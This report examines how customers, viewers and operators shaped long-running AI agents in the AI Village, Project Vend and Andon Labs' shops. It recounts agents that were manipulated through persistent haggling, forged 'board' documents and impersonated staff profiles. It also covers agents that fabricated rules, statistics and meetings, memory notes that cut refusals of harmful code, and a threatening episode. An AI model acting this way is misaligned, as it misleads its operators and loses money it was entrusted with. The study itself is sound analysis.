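# How people shape the behaviour of long-running AI agents, and how to tell their influence from the agent's own change

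## What is a long-running agent, and how can people change it?

A long-running agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools for days or months, and that carries information from one session to the next. Companies and researchers have had such agents manage small shops, appear on livestreams and post on social networks. People there bargain with them, advise them, troll them and sometimes rewrite their instructions. If an agent behaves differently after a month, the cause may be the people it is dealing with now, or something that people from earlier weeks left in its notes or its training. The agent may also have drifted in a way that it would have without any of these people. Working out which explanation fits requires a rough understanding of how the agent works.

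### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. It cannot click, type or keep information from one call to the next by itself. The program around it, which developers call the scaffold, does these things for it. The scaffold sends a prompt that describes the situation and lists the available tools. The model names an action, and the scaffold carries it out and includes the result in the next prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, a programming agent that runs on the user's own machine. The model either gives a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, OpenAI's program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

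The model works only from its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its prompt. A person can therefore affect such an agent only through a prompt or the weights. A shopper's angry review affects a shop agent only if the review, or a consequence such as a drop in sales, appears in text that the model reads.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. An agent that clicks and types for hours fills this window, so the scaffold has to drop some of the text. Most designs let the agent write notes first.

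### How an agent gets from one day to the next

The AI Village is a good example because its organisers have described in detail how it works. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. The agents are built on models from several companies, and each has its own computer with internet access. They share a group chat and pursue a common goal, such as organising a park cleanup.

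According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agent's prompt has three parts. The first is basic information about the situation and the tools, written by the staff. The second is the agent's memory, which the agent writes itself. The third is recent events: messages in the group chat, and the agent's own latest actions with the thoughts that went with them. About every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a tool named "consolidate" to write down everything it chooses to keep from its current context. The scaffold adds this entry to the end of the existing memory and starts a fresh session. When the memory grows past a set length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter.

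The staff do not allow a drastic cut, since an agent could wipe out most of what it knows in one go. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) covers a day in May when the agents had the task of making better use of their notes. One of them tried to shrink its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and the scaffold refused, because a rewrite has to run to at least 7,500. (An AI model wrote the account of that day, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.)

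Notes of this kind leave out information. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes omits that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. The notes can also lose the agent's doubts, which is harder to notice. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough summaries only the conclusion remains. For example, an agent that was fairly sure on Tuesday that it had checked a document might read in its notes on Friday simply that it had.

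An instruction in memory does not always change what an agent does. On the day that AI Digest describes, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 worked out why it had once sent the same feedback twice. Its memory held a rule to look for its own earlier messages, but it had not followed the rule. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Anyone tracing human influence who finds a person's advice in an agent's notes therefore still has to check whether the advice changed any action.

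### Interlocutors, audiences and operators

An interlocutor is a person who exchanges messages with the agent, such as a customer or a viewer who types in the chat. The audience is the people who watch, vote on or share what the agent does, whether or not they write to it. The operator is the person or organisation that configures, prompts, approves or restarts the agent.

In the Village, the AI Digest staff are the operators. They set a goal, usually each Monday, send one to four steering messages in a typical week, and give some models extra instructions (the Gemini agents get a reminder never to make more than one tool call in a response). Strangers who email an agent are interlocutors. Viewers were too until August 2025, when the staff closed the group chat to them, and they are now an audience. They can still influence the agents indirectly by suggesting goals, which AI Digest invites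 them to do. If the staff adopt a suggestion, it reaches the agents as an operator's message, so a count of only the messages viewers send to agents would miss this influence.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, makes similar distinctions. Operators build products on the model and communicate with it mostly through the system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation. Users write to it in the conversation itself. A single developer can be both, since the role depends on a person's place in the exchange. Anthropic also describes "non-principal humans", such as the other party when Claude translates for someone. Claude should consider their interests but does not act on their behalf. If a user passes on an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information and need not obey them.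 So if the training has worked as Anthropic intends, the same sentence may affect the agent's behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on who sends it and through what channel.

### Four places where influence can sit

People can influence an agent through its current context window, its memory, its standing instructions (the system prompt and the configuration files that the model reads at every step) or its weights.

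| Place | Who usually writes it | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Interlocutors, operators, tools and the agent | Until the scaffold clears or shortens it | The operator, if the scaffold keeps logs; interlocutors see their own part |
| Memory | The agent | Until the agent or a person edits or deletes it | The operator; interlocutors only as far as the product lets them |
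| Standing instructions | The operator | Until someone edits them | The operator; interlocutors often cannot |
| Weights | The developer, through training | As long as that version of the model stays in use | The developer can test the model, but nobody can read one person's share off the numbers |

Real products don't always fit neatly into these rows. A chat message in the Village can outlast a consolidation, since the prompt for a new session includes recent chat, as Kozobarich notes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an instruction given only in conversation may disappear when the program compacts a long conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can preserve it by putting it in the project's main CLAUDE.md file, which the program rereads from disk after compaction. The user can also ask Claude to add it to the file, which turns an interlocutor's message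 into a standing instruction.

Claude Code also keeps a separate set of notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. These are plain text files that people can read and edit, and they stay until someone deletes them. The program deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, so a later investigator may find a note but be unable to see the conversation that led to it.

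ChatGPT gives its users a narrower view of what it remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary of what the system may use about a person, which does not necessarily include every detail. A user therefore cannot rule out a memory because it is missing from the summary. The list of sources under a reply may also omit factors that shaped the reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

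Memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without any change to the model's weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of programming tasks and distil strategies from them into notes, then tested it on requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with the notes in its context, using the same underlying model. Because the comparison was with no notes at all, some of the drop may come from the longer prompt rather than from what the notes contained.

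A person can change thousands of agents at once, without interacting with any of them, by editing the standing instructions they follow. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its agents fetch a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and follow it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six edits within their 40 days of data. Around 1 March, the site's operators redesigned the checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The edit is the most likely cause, but this is not proven, because the later figure covers only four days and no group of agents kept the old checklist for comparison.

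The weights are the slowest of the four to change and the hardest to trace. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on. It does not do this by default for business accounts. What a person contributes this way affects everyone who uses the resulting model. Zerhoudi and colleagues try to detect the model's contribution from outside by calling behaviour "model-driven" if it persisted through all six edits, as the agents' flattering tone did. That inference is weak for tone, because none of the six edits listed in the paper aimed to change it. An instruction about tone might have done so.

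Shao and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, in which an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow can change. In this report, tools and workflows that the operator sets up count as standing instructions. Scripts and files that the agent makes for itself and reuses in later sessions count as memory.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a customer, Ada, asks a shop agent for 20% off a box of tea, and the agent agrees. The next customer pays full price. When Ada comes back a week later, the agent has no record of her, and she pays full price too. Her request had an immediate effect, which is a change in behaviour that lasts only while the person's message is in the context window.

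Now suppose the agent wrote a note at the end of Monday's session saying that Ada is a regular and gets a fifth off. The following week she orders tea, and the agent lowers the price without being asked. This is a carried-over effect, a change caused by people that persists through memory, standing instructions or weights after the exchange ends. It can also reach people other than the one who started it. If the note had said that customers respond well to discounts, strangers would have paid less too.

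Suppose instead that neither Ada nor anyone else writes to the agent. It keeps reading its stock figures and condensing its notes. After three weeks of rewriting, a remark that tea might be selling slowly has become a rule to cut the price of tea. This is a self-generated change, one that occurs as the agent runs without human messages. People still influence the agent through the operator's standing instructions.

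Published labels do not always match these distinctions. As one example of an agent going astray through its own evolution, Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns from its records that refunds bring good feedback, and begins to offer refunds nobody asked for. No attacker is involved, and the agent drew the lesson itself. But customers gave the good feedback, so in this report's terms the unrequested refunds are a carried-over effect.

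### Why "the humans or the memory?" is not a clean choice

Two lines of notation show the difficulty. They simplify the scheme in a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*:

$$b_t = f(W, S, M_t, x_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = g(M_t, x_t, b_t)$$

$b_t$ is what the agent does in session $t$, $W$ is the weights, $S$ is the standing instructions, $M_t$ is the memory at the start of the session, and $x_t$ is the messages and other input that arrive during it. In the top line, behaviour depends on all four and on chance, since the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways. In the bottom line, the next memory depends on the old memory, the input and the agent's own behaviour. Hu and colleagues split this into finer steps. Their agent forms new entries, merges them with old ones, and later retrieves only the part that seems relevant, so a note can stay in memory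 and never reach the model. Where the model writes its own notes, as in the Village, $W$ and $S$ also shape $g$, so two models that hold the same conversation may write down different things.

Put Ada's two visits into the formula and her second one becomes

$$b_2 = f(W, S, g(M_1, x_1, b_1), x_2)$$

The memory term includes her Monday request, $x_1$. If the note is deleted before she returns, she pays the full price. She also pays the full price if the note-taking is left alone but Monday's request is removed, because the agent has nothing to note. Judged by each test alone, the note and the request would each account for the entire discount, for a total of 200%. Monday's request affects the following week through the memory, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the discount. Researchers can instead ask what the agent would have done if a particular message had never arrived,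 or if a particular note had been missing while every message stayed the same. If they can copy the agent, they can measure both effects.

People also change in response to the agent. Ada may have come back only because she got a discount. In that case, $x_2$ depends on $b_1$, and even the "current" messages partly reflect what the agent did before.

Kozobarich reports a case from the Village in which human input and the agents' own distortion are very hard to separate. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to nonprofits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all further outreach should mention it. By the end they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million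 potential beneficiaries. The email prompted this claim but contained nothing like it. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated, so a person may not have written it.

An agent's memory can also contradict what an operator has said. After a technical fault got one agent voted out of a game, a Village administrator explained that the fault had been real. Another agent later recorded in its memory that the first agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

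### Selection of what outsiders see

People can also change how outsiders see an agent without changing the agent. Publishers do this when they choose which outputs to release, and audiences do it when they share the funniest clip. In the notation, $b_t$ stays the same and observers see only part of it.

The Village has several such filters. An agent needs staff approval before it contacts a real person who has not written first, and the staff approve only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient. They added this rule after seeing that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. The messages that get through therefore make the agents look more considerate than their drafts do. In rare cases, the staff have also retired an agent that kept disrupting the others, which makes the group look calmer even though the remaining agents have not changed. The agents also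 produce so much that AI Digest can publicise only a fraction of it, but researchers can check that fraction against more than a year of transcripts that AI Digest has opened to them.

Approval can be both selection and influence. When the staff reject a message, the scaffold passes the refusal to the agent as text in its context window. The agent may then copy that text into its notes at the next consolidation.

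## What did bargaining customers do to AI shopkeepers?

Customers have a reason to influence a shop agent, because any discount they talk it into saves them money. A shop also records prices, discount codes and balances, which gives researchers something to count. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses.

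### One agent and a small fridge

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, "Claudius", ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes to check later and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. The customers were Anthropic employees, and Anthropic reports that they immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave. Ordinary shoppers would probably have tried less hard.

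One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then ordered cubes too, and the agent began to describe "specialty metal items" as a separate category. It quoted prices for them without doing any research. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid.

The tungsten cube joke clearly had effects after the conversation ended, but the agent's memory may not explain all of them. The trend was partly a fashion among the staff, and each order gave the agent a new message to respond to. Once cubes were in stock, the agent could also have been reminded of them by seeing them in the inventory figures, even if its notes had never mentioned tungsten. The bulk purchase looks like an effect carried over from the earlier conversation, but confirming this would require knowing how many orders were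 already waiting when the agent made it.

Another employee suggested that the agent take pre-orders for specialised items. The agent then announced a "Custom Concierge" service to everyone in its Slack channel. One person's advice changed what it offered to all its customers.

### The discounts that came back

Employees talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes, which many other people then used to get their quoted prices reduced. It also gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent replied that this was an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

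Customers may have pressed the agent until it gave in again. Or the plan may have dropped out of its context window before it was saved to its notes, or been saved there and had no effect. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase, and speculates that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests.

These explanations are compatible. In the notation used earlier, the trained helpfulness is in $W$, the lost plan is missing from $M_t$ and the new request is in $x_t$, and a given discount may have needed all three. A model that tends to agree with people would agree with a critic of discounts as readily as with the next person who wanted one. If so, the agent may never have firmly decided against discounts, even though it agreed with the critic and then granted a discount a few days later.

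A tendency to please people explains the agent's discounts better than it explains its behaviour as a whole. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. When another pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, it made no change. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

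The agent's logs could narrow down the question. If the plan was in the context window when the agent issued the next code, the agent had not lost it. If the agent brought discounts back without anyone asking, it was not responding to current pressure. Researchers could also give a fresh copy of the model the same instructions and no history. If that copy grants a discount to the first person who asks, the behaviour can be explained without weeks of haggling or a missing note. Anthropic's account does not settle any of these points.

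Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It covers seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, where the agents used six different models and served more than 500 people. Andon Labs describes all of its agents as very sycophantic and lists giving discounts despite explicit instructions not to as a common mistake. If those instructions were in the system prompt, the agents read them at every step, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the discounts. However, this evidence may not be independent of Project Vend, because some agents in the report's examples trade as "Vendings and Stuff", the name that Claudius chose for its own business.

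### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent became hostile and threatened to find other restocking services. That night, it claimed it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the television series, to sign its contract. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

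It was April Fool's Day, and the agent's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, the agent learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. The agent gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic reports no human message that set off the Sarah story, so the episode seems to have started with the agent itself. But the operators had given the agent a misleading picture of its situation. They had told it that it was using email when it was using Slack, and it didn't know that Andon Labs was playing its wholesaler.

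People challenged the agent next, and its claims then grew stranger. This order suggests, but doesn't prove, that the challenges made things worse. An agent with one false story in its context window may build on it whether or not anyone objects. The recovery is just as hard to attribute. The employees' questions, the calendar and the false note could each have contributed. The agent wrote the note itself, but in response to a problem that people had raised. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the confusion, and that it is not entirely clear how the agent recovered.

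Researchers could learn more by making several copies of the agent just after it first mentioned Sarah, and having someone contradict only some of the copies. They could also copy it on 1 April, delete the note about the security meeting from half the copies, and see which ones still claimed to be human the next day.

### Customers who changed the rules for everyone

Customers sometimes changed more than a single price. Andon Labs describes a customer who asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent then graded the customers it replied to, often giving them nine or ten out of ten. The same agent launched a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, including expensive special orders.

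A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark asked whether he could buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. "Ben" ordered a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. "Adam" asked about a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent quoted him $1.

Andon Labs thinks the agent focused far more on the scores than on profit. That is plausible, but the agent might have agreed to the same deals without any scores. The scores began with one customer and then appeared in replies to others, so that customer's request kept affecting the agent after their exchange ended. In the second phase of Project Vend, employees got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Researchers could use a harmless marker like this as a tracer, recording which customers see it and when it disappears.

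People also corrected the agents. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and reported costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs has found that reminding an agent of its profit goal effectively counters the constant exploitative requests, whether the reminder comes from staff or a friendly customer. People may therefore be as responsible for a quiet week at one of these shops as for a disastrous one, and removing all human messages would remove the corrections along with the pressure.

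Agents could not always tell who was writing to them, because the Slack connection originally showed them only users' names. People exploited this by creating a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convincing an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete purchases. An investigator who sorted those messages by apparent sender would have blamed the operator for what customers did.

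### Why did the second phase go better?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed many things by then, and any of several changes could have improved the results on its own.

| What was different | How it could have helped |
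|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) | Different training may have made the agent less ready to agree |
| Revised instructions and required checks | The agent researched prices and delivery times before quoting them |
| Inventory records that always showed the purchase cost | The agent could see when a price was below cost |
| A customer database and payment links | The agent could keep track of orders and collect money before it bought anything |
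| A second agent acting as "CEO" | Financial decisions needed approval |
| A separate agent for merchandise | Claudius could concentrate on food and drink |
| More machines, in San Francisco, New York and London | The shop had new customers, with different habits |
| Regular customers tired of pressing for deals | The agent had fewer requests to refuse |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the changes with the most impact. That makes sense, because an agent that looks up an item's cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. But Anthropic can't say how large their effect was, because it had no otherwise identical shop without the checks and kept adjusting the set-up throughout.

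A single measure of the "CEO" agent's effect can be misleading. The agent, named Seymour Cash, set sales targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

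Anthropic doesn't give the amounts needed to tell whether customers got less out of the shop overall. In an invented example, the shop grants 100 discounts worth $2 each in some period before the change, along with ten free items, ten refunds and ten store credits worth $10 each, for a total of $500. With the reported changes, it would grant 20 discounts, five free items, 30 refunds and 20 credits, for a total of $590. The agents would have given away more money even though their record on discounts had greatly improved. With larger discounts and smaller refunds, the total could have fallen. Some refunds may also have been reasonable, for example if an order never arrived.

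Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of the CEO. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. They also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", with no customer involved.

### What if the customers just got bored?

Anthropic mentions that it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. This could matter a great deal. The number of discounts in a week depends on how many people ask and on how often the agent agrees:

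$$D = N \times p$$

$D$ is the number of discounts, $N$ is the number of requests, and $p$ is the share of requests that the agent grants. If employees ask 100 times and the agent agrees half the time, it gives 50 discounts. If they get bored and ask only 20 times, it gives 10. Discounts fall by 80% even though the agent is just as easy to persuade. Anthropic reports the change in $D$ but not in $N$, so readers can't tell how much $p$ changed.

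Counting the requests in the Slack logs would help but not be enough, because the half-hearted customers probably give up first. The skilled and stubborn ones who remain would make harder requests on average, so $p$could stay the same or even rise although the agent had become more resistant. To compare two periods fairly, researchers would have to present the same requests to the agent from each period.

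The employees had also largely moved on to other tricks, which a count of discounts leaves out. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law banning such contracts. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO. The people running the project had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash.

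Eventually even these attempts slowed down. Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off and looked for people who hadn't played with the agent before.

### Seventy journalists

Late in 2025, Anthropic handed Claudius to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, which in effect raised $N$ again with new people. Wilkins describes what happened in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit from popular products. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. It refused some early requests, and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

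Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. After exchanging some 140 messages with the agent, the investigative reporter Katherine Long convinced it to run an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything was free. Another staff member soon persuaded it that charging for goods at any time was against *Journal* policy, and prices fell to zero. Others got it to buy wine, a live fish and the PlayStation 5.

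Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, stopped the free promotion. Long then presented forged documents in which "the board" suspended the CEO's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash resisted for a while but then accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The project ended after three weeks with Claudius about $1,000 in debt.

The trial is evidence that the second-phase improvements had not made the agents generally hard to manipulate. It is weaker evidence that boredom explained the drop in discounts, because the reporters had been invited to break the system and used different methods from office workers who wanted a cheap snack. Anthropic says that the newsroom tested the set-ups from both phases, but Wilkins tells the events as one story, so it isn't clear which tricks worked on which set-up.

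Claudius may not have changed at all between the firm refusal and the giveaway. With more people trying, somebody is more likely to find an approach that works. If each person has a 3% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ people succeeds is

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

If each person had, say, a 3% chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14% with five people and 88% with 70. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't really in a shared channel. Once the agent had made everything free for two hours, the next person could start bargaining from there.

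Another possible explanation is the context window. As conversations pile up, the instruction to make a profit becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, and the scaffold may drop earlier decisions to make room. Andon Labs had seen its agents give customers false information when the correct facts no longer fitted in the window. The number of simultaneous requests could matter too. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the agent is really good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

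It is difficult to separate this from the simpler explanation that the reporters pushed harder, because each of Long's messages added pressure and filled the window at the same time. An experiment could pull the two apart. Researchers would take copies of the agent from the start of the trial and give all of them the same final appeal to make everything free:

- Some copies would receive the appeal with an almost empty context window.
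- Some would receive it after a long stretch of ordinary shop business, as long as the exchange with Long.
- Some would receive it after the actual exchange.

A full context window would be the likely cause if the copies with ordinary shop business gave in about as often as those with the real exchange, and both gave in far more often than the copies with an empty window. If only the copies with the real exchange gave in far more often, what Long wrote would matter more than the amount of text. Each version would need many runs to average out chance.

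Reminding the agent of its profit goal late in the run would not show whether a full context window or the customers' persistence had changed its behaviour. The reminder might work by restoring an instruction that the model had lost track of, but it might just as well work by countering the customers' pressure. The forged documents need a separate test, because a fresh agent with no way to check who sits on the board might accept them immediately, without a full window or persistent customers.

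### The shops of 2026

Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public, starting with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

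The shop has provided little evidence about bargaining so far because it has few customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. He bought a can of soda from Luna, the AI agent, over a telephone and describes no haggling. The fund had fallen to $60,000 by then. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, so if rent is paid from the same fund, it could explain nearly all of the fall even if Luna gave no discounts.

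The shop offers a clearer example of a memory failure than the abandoned discount plan. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

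The policy had no visible effect until the operator, Andon Labs, told Luna to look it up. But Andon Labs also asked, at the same time, a question that suggested the worker might have to go. Giving one copy of Luna only the question, and another only the instruction to look up the policy, would show which mattered. Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's patience is relevant to the discounts because it suggests that an agent can be lenient even when nobody is haggling over prices, although the worker may well have offered excuses.

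At the Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in 2026, an agent called Mona made expensive mistakes that no customer had asked for. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, so customers see Mona's errors but not its sensible orders. Some of the losses at Anthropic's shop could also have come from poor judgement rather than pressure from customers.

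Customers of these businesses aren't quite ordinary either. Many of the café's visitors come to see how AI might change everyday jobs, according to Euronews (2026). They may be gentler with the agent than Anthropic's employees were, or more inclined to test it. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Some of those sales may have come from curiosity that fades, as it did at Anthropic.

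Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* lists tungsten cubes among the things that Luna sells. Luna may have picked up the idea from something written about Project Vend, in its training data or on the web. If so, an employee's tungsten joke from 2025 influenced a different agent in a different shop. Someone at Andon Labs may also have suggested it. The listing doesn't show where the idea came from, but a record of the messages and searches before the order might.

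In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the voice of its AI agent, Luna, the agent responds to a commenter who wanted logs showing which decisions were human and which were the AI's. Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. But one of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, according to Slashdot, that he feels almost as if he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Andon Labs says in a blog passage carried by Observer that it monitors every interaction, so it should be able to check which account is more accurate.

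## What changed when viewers were shut out of the AI Village chat?

The shops in Project Vend always had customers, so nobody could watch the same agents with and without them. The AI Village allows a closer comparison, because AI Digest closed its group chat to viewers after the first few months and kept the agents running. Any behaviour that viewers had been causing should then have become rarer, either at once or gradually, as traces of it disappeared from the agents' notes.

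Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, recalls that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The Village then had four agents running for two hours a day. The staff closed the chat because newer models no longer needed viewers' help, and to see what the agents would do by themselves.

### What viewers got the agents to do

On the first day, viewers began distracting the agents from their task of raising money for charity. According to AI Digest, a viewer asked OpenAI's o1 to play the word game Wordle, and it did. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* mentions other agents that watched cat videos, programmed an arcade game and gave maths tutoring in Spanish at viewers' request. The staff had to moderate the chat earlier than planned.

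Some requests had longer consequences. In late June 2025, the agents began competing to run the most profitable online merchandise store. On the second day, viewers posted invented market news, claiming that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that a presidential decree was subsidising Japanese bears. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to squirrel designs and then to bears, citing the false figures, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed an "AI VILLAGE SQUIRREL SQUAD" shirt. An AI model wrote this account too, like most of the summaries on the Village timeline.

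The link from the viewers' messages to Gemini's designs is unusually clear, because the agent named its source. Any later effects of the messages are harder to establish. If the shirt went on sale, the product list could have kept reminding Claude 3.7 Sonnet of squirrels, much as tungsten cubes in the stock figures could have reminded Claudius of metal. The same agent later built its marketing on Japanese cultural themes, which may have come from the Japanese bears or may be a coincidence. The agent's notes from the time in between might show which.

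A few days into the same competition, a viewer suggested that Claude Opus 4 act as a "dark overlord". The agent announced the rise of its empire for days, until Binksmith asked it to stop. The viewer's message had probably left the context window long before then. The role could have persisted because Opus wrote it into its memory, because it picked the role up again from its own recent messages in the chat, or because other viewers kept encouraging it.

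Viewers also changed how the agents organised themselves. In *The AI Village*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded in mid-2025, Binksmith says that o3, another OpenAI model, had appointed itself "ops lead" and was giving the others orders. He thinks viewers suggested an election. One agent voted for a new leader, one voted to keep o3, and one missed the vote because of technical trouble. o3 then cited a nonexistent rule that a missing vote counted for the current leader. The agents also surveyed people who had attended their event in a San Francisco park about the leadership. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a summary of a week in June, reports that nine of the 13 respondents favoured rotating leadership, and that o3 drew up a calendar of weekly turns. A suggestion in the chat had thus contributed to a written schedule that agents could follow weeks later, as had the survey respondents, most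 of whom may never have written in the chat.

In the same week, a viewer promoted "7D OS", a scheme for organising the agents' work under seven headings such as Mind, Void and Center. o3 claimed that the team had been tracking some of these since March and had become 18% faster, although the Village had only started in April. Other viewers warned that the scheme was an attempt to hijack the agents, and questioned o3 until it admitted that the supporting document existed only in its private drafts. The agents then went back to other work. If the staff had closed the chat a week earlier, they would have shut out both the viewer who distracted the agents and the viewers who helped end the distraction.

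The most direct evidence that viewers affected what an agent stored in its memory comes from Claude Opus 4. Binksmith says it kept a running list of which people in the chat were helpful and which were not to be trusted, because some had tried to jailbreak or distract the agents. The list could have affected whose advice Opus took, but a researcher who read only the chat would have missed it, because the agents rarely dismissed anyone openly.

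### Comparing the months before and after

A simple comparison would take the average of some measure before the closure and subtract the average after it. This would be misleading if the measure was already changing. An interrupted time series deals with this by comparing both the level and the trend on each side of a dated change. In its simplest form, and leaving out chance variation, it fits

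$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,D_t\,(t - T)$$

Here $y_t$ is the measure in week $t$, and $T$ is the first week after the closure. $D_t$ is 0 before week $T$ and 1 from then on. $b$ is the trend before the closure, $c$ is the jump at the closure, and $d$ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Suppose that 30% of the agents' actions in the first week have nothing to do with their goal, and that this share falls by half a percentage point a week as the staff improve the set-up, reaching 24% in week 13. The staff then close the chat, and the share in week 14 is 17.5%, six points below the 23.5% expected from the old trend. If the share then keeps falling at the old rate for another 12 weeks, the average after the closure is 12.5 points lower than the average before it. The old trend alone would have produced 6.5 of those points, more than half of the difference.

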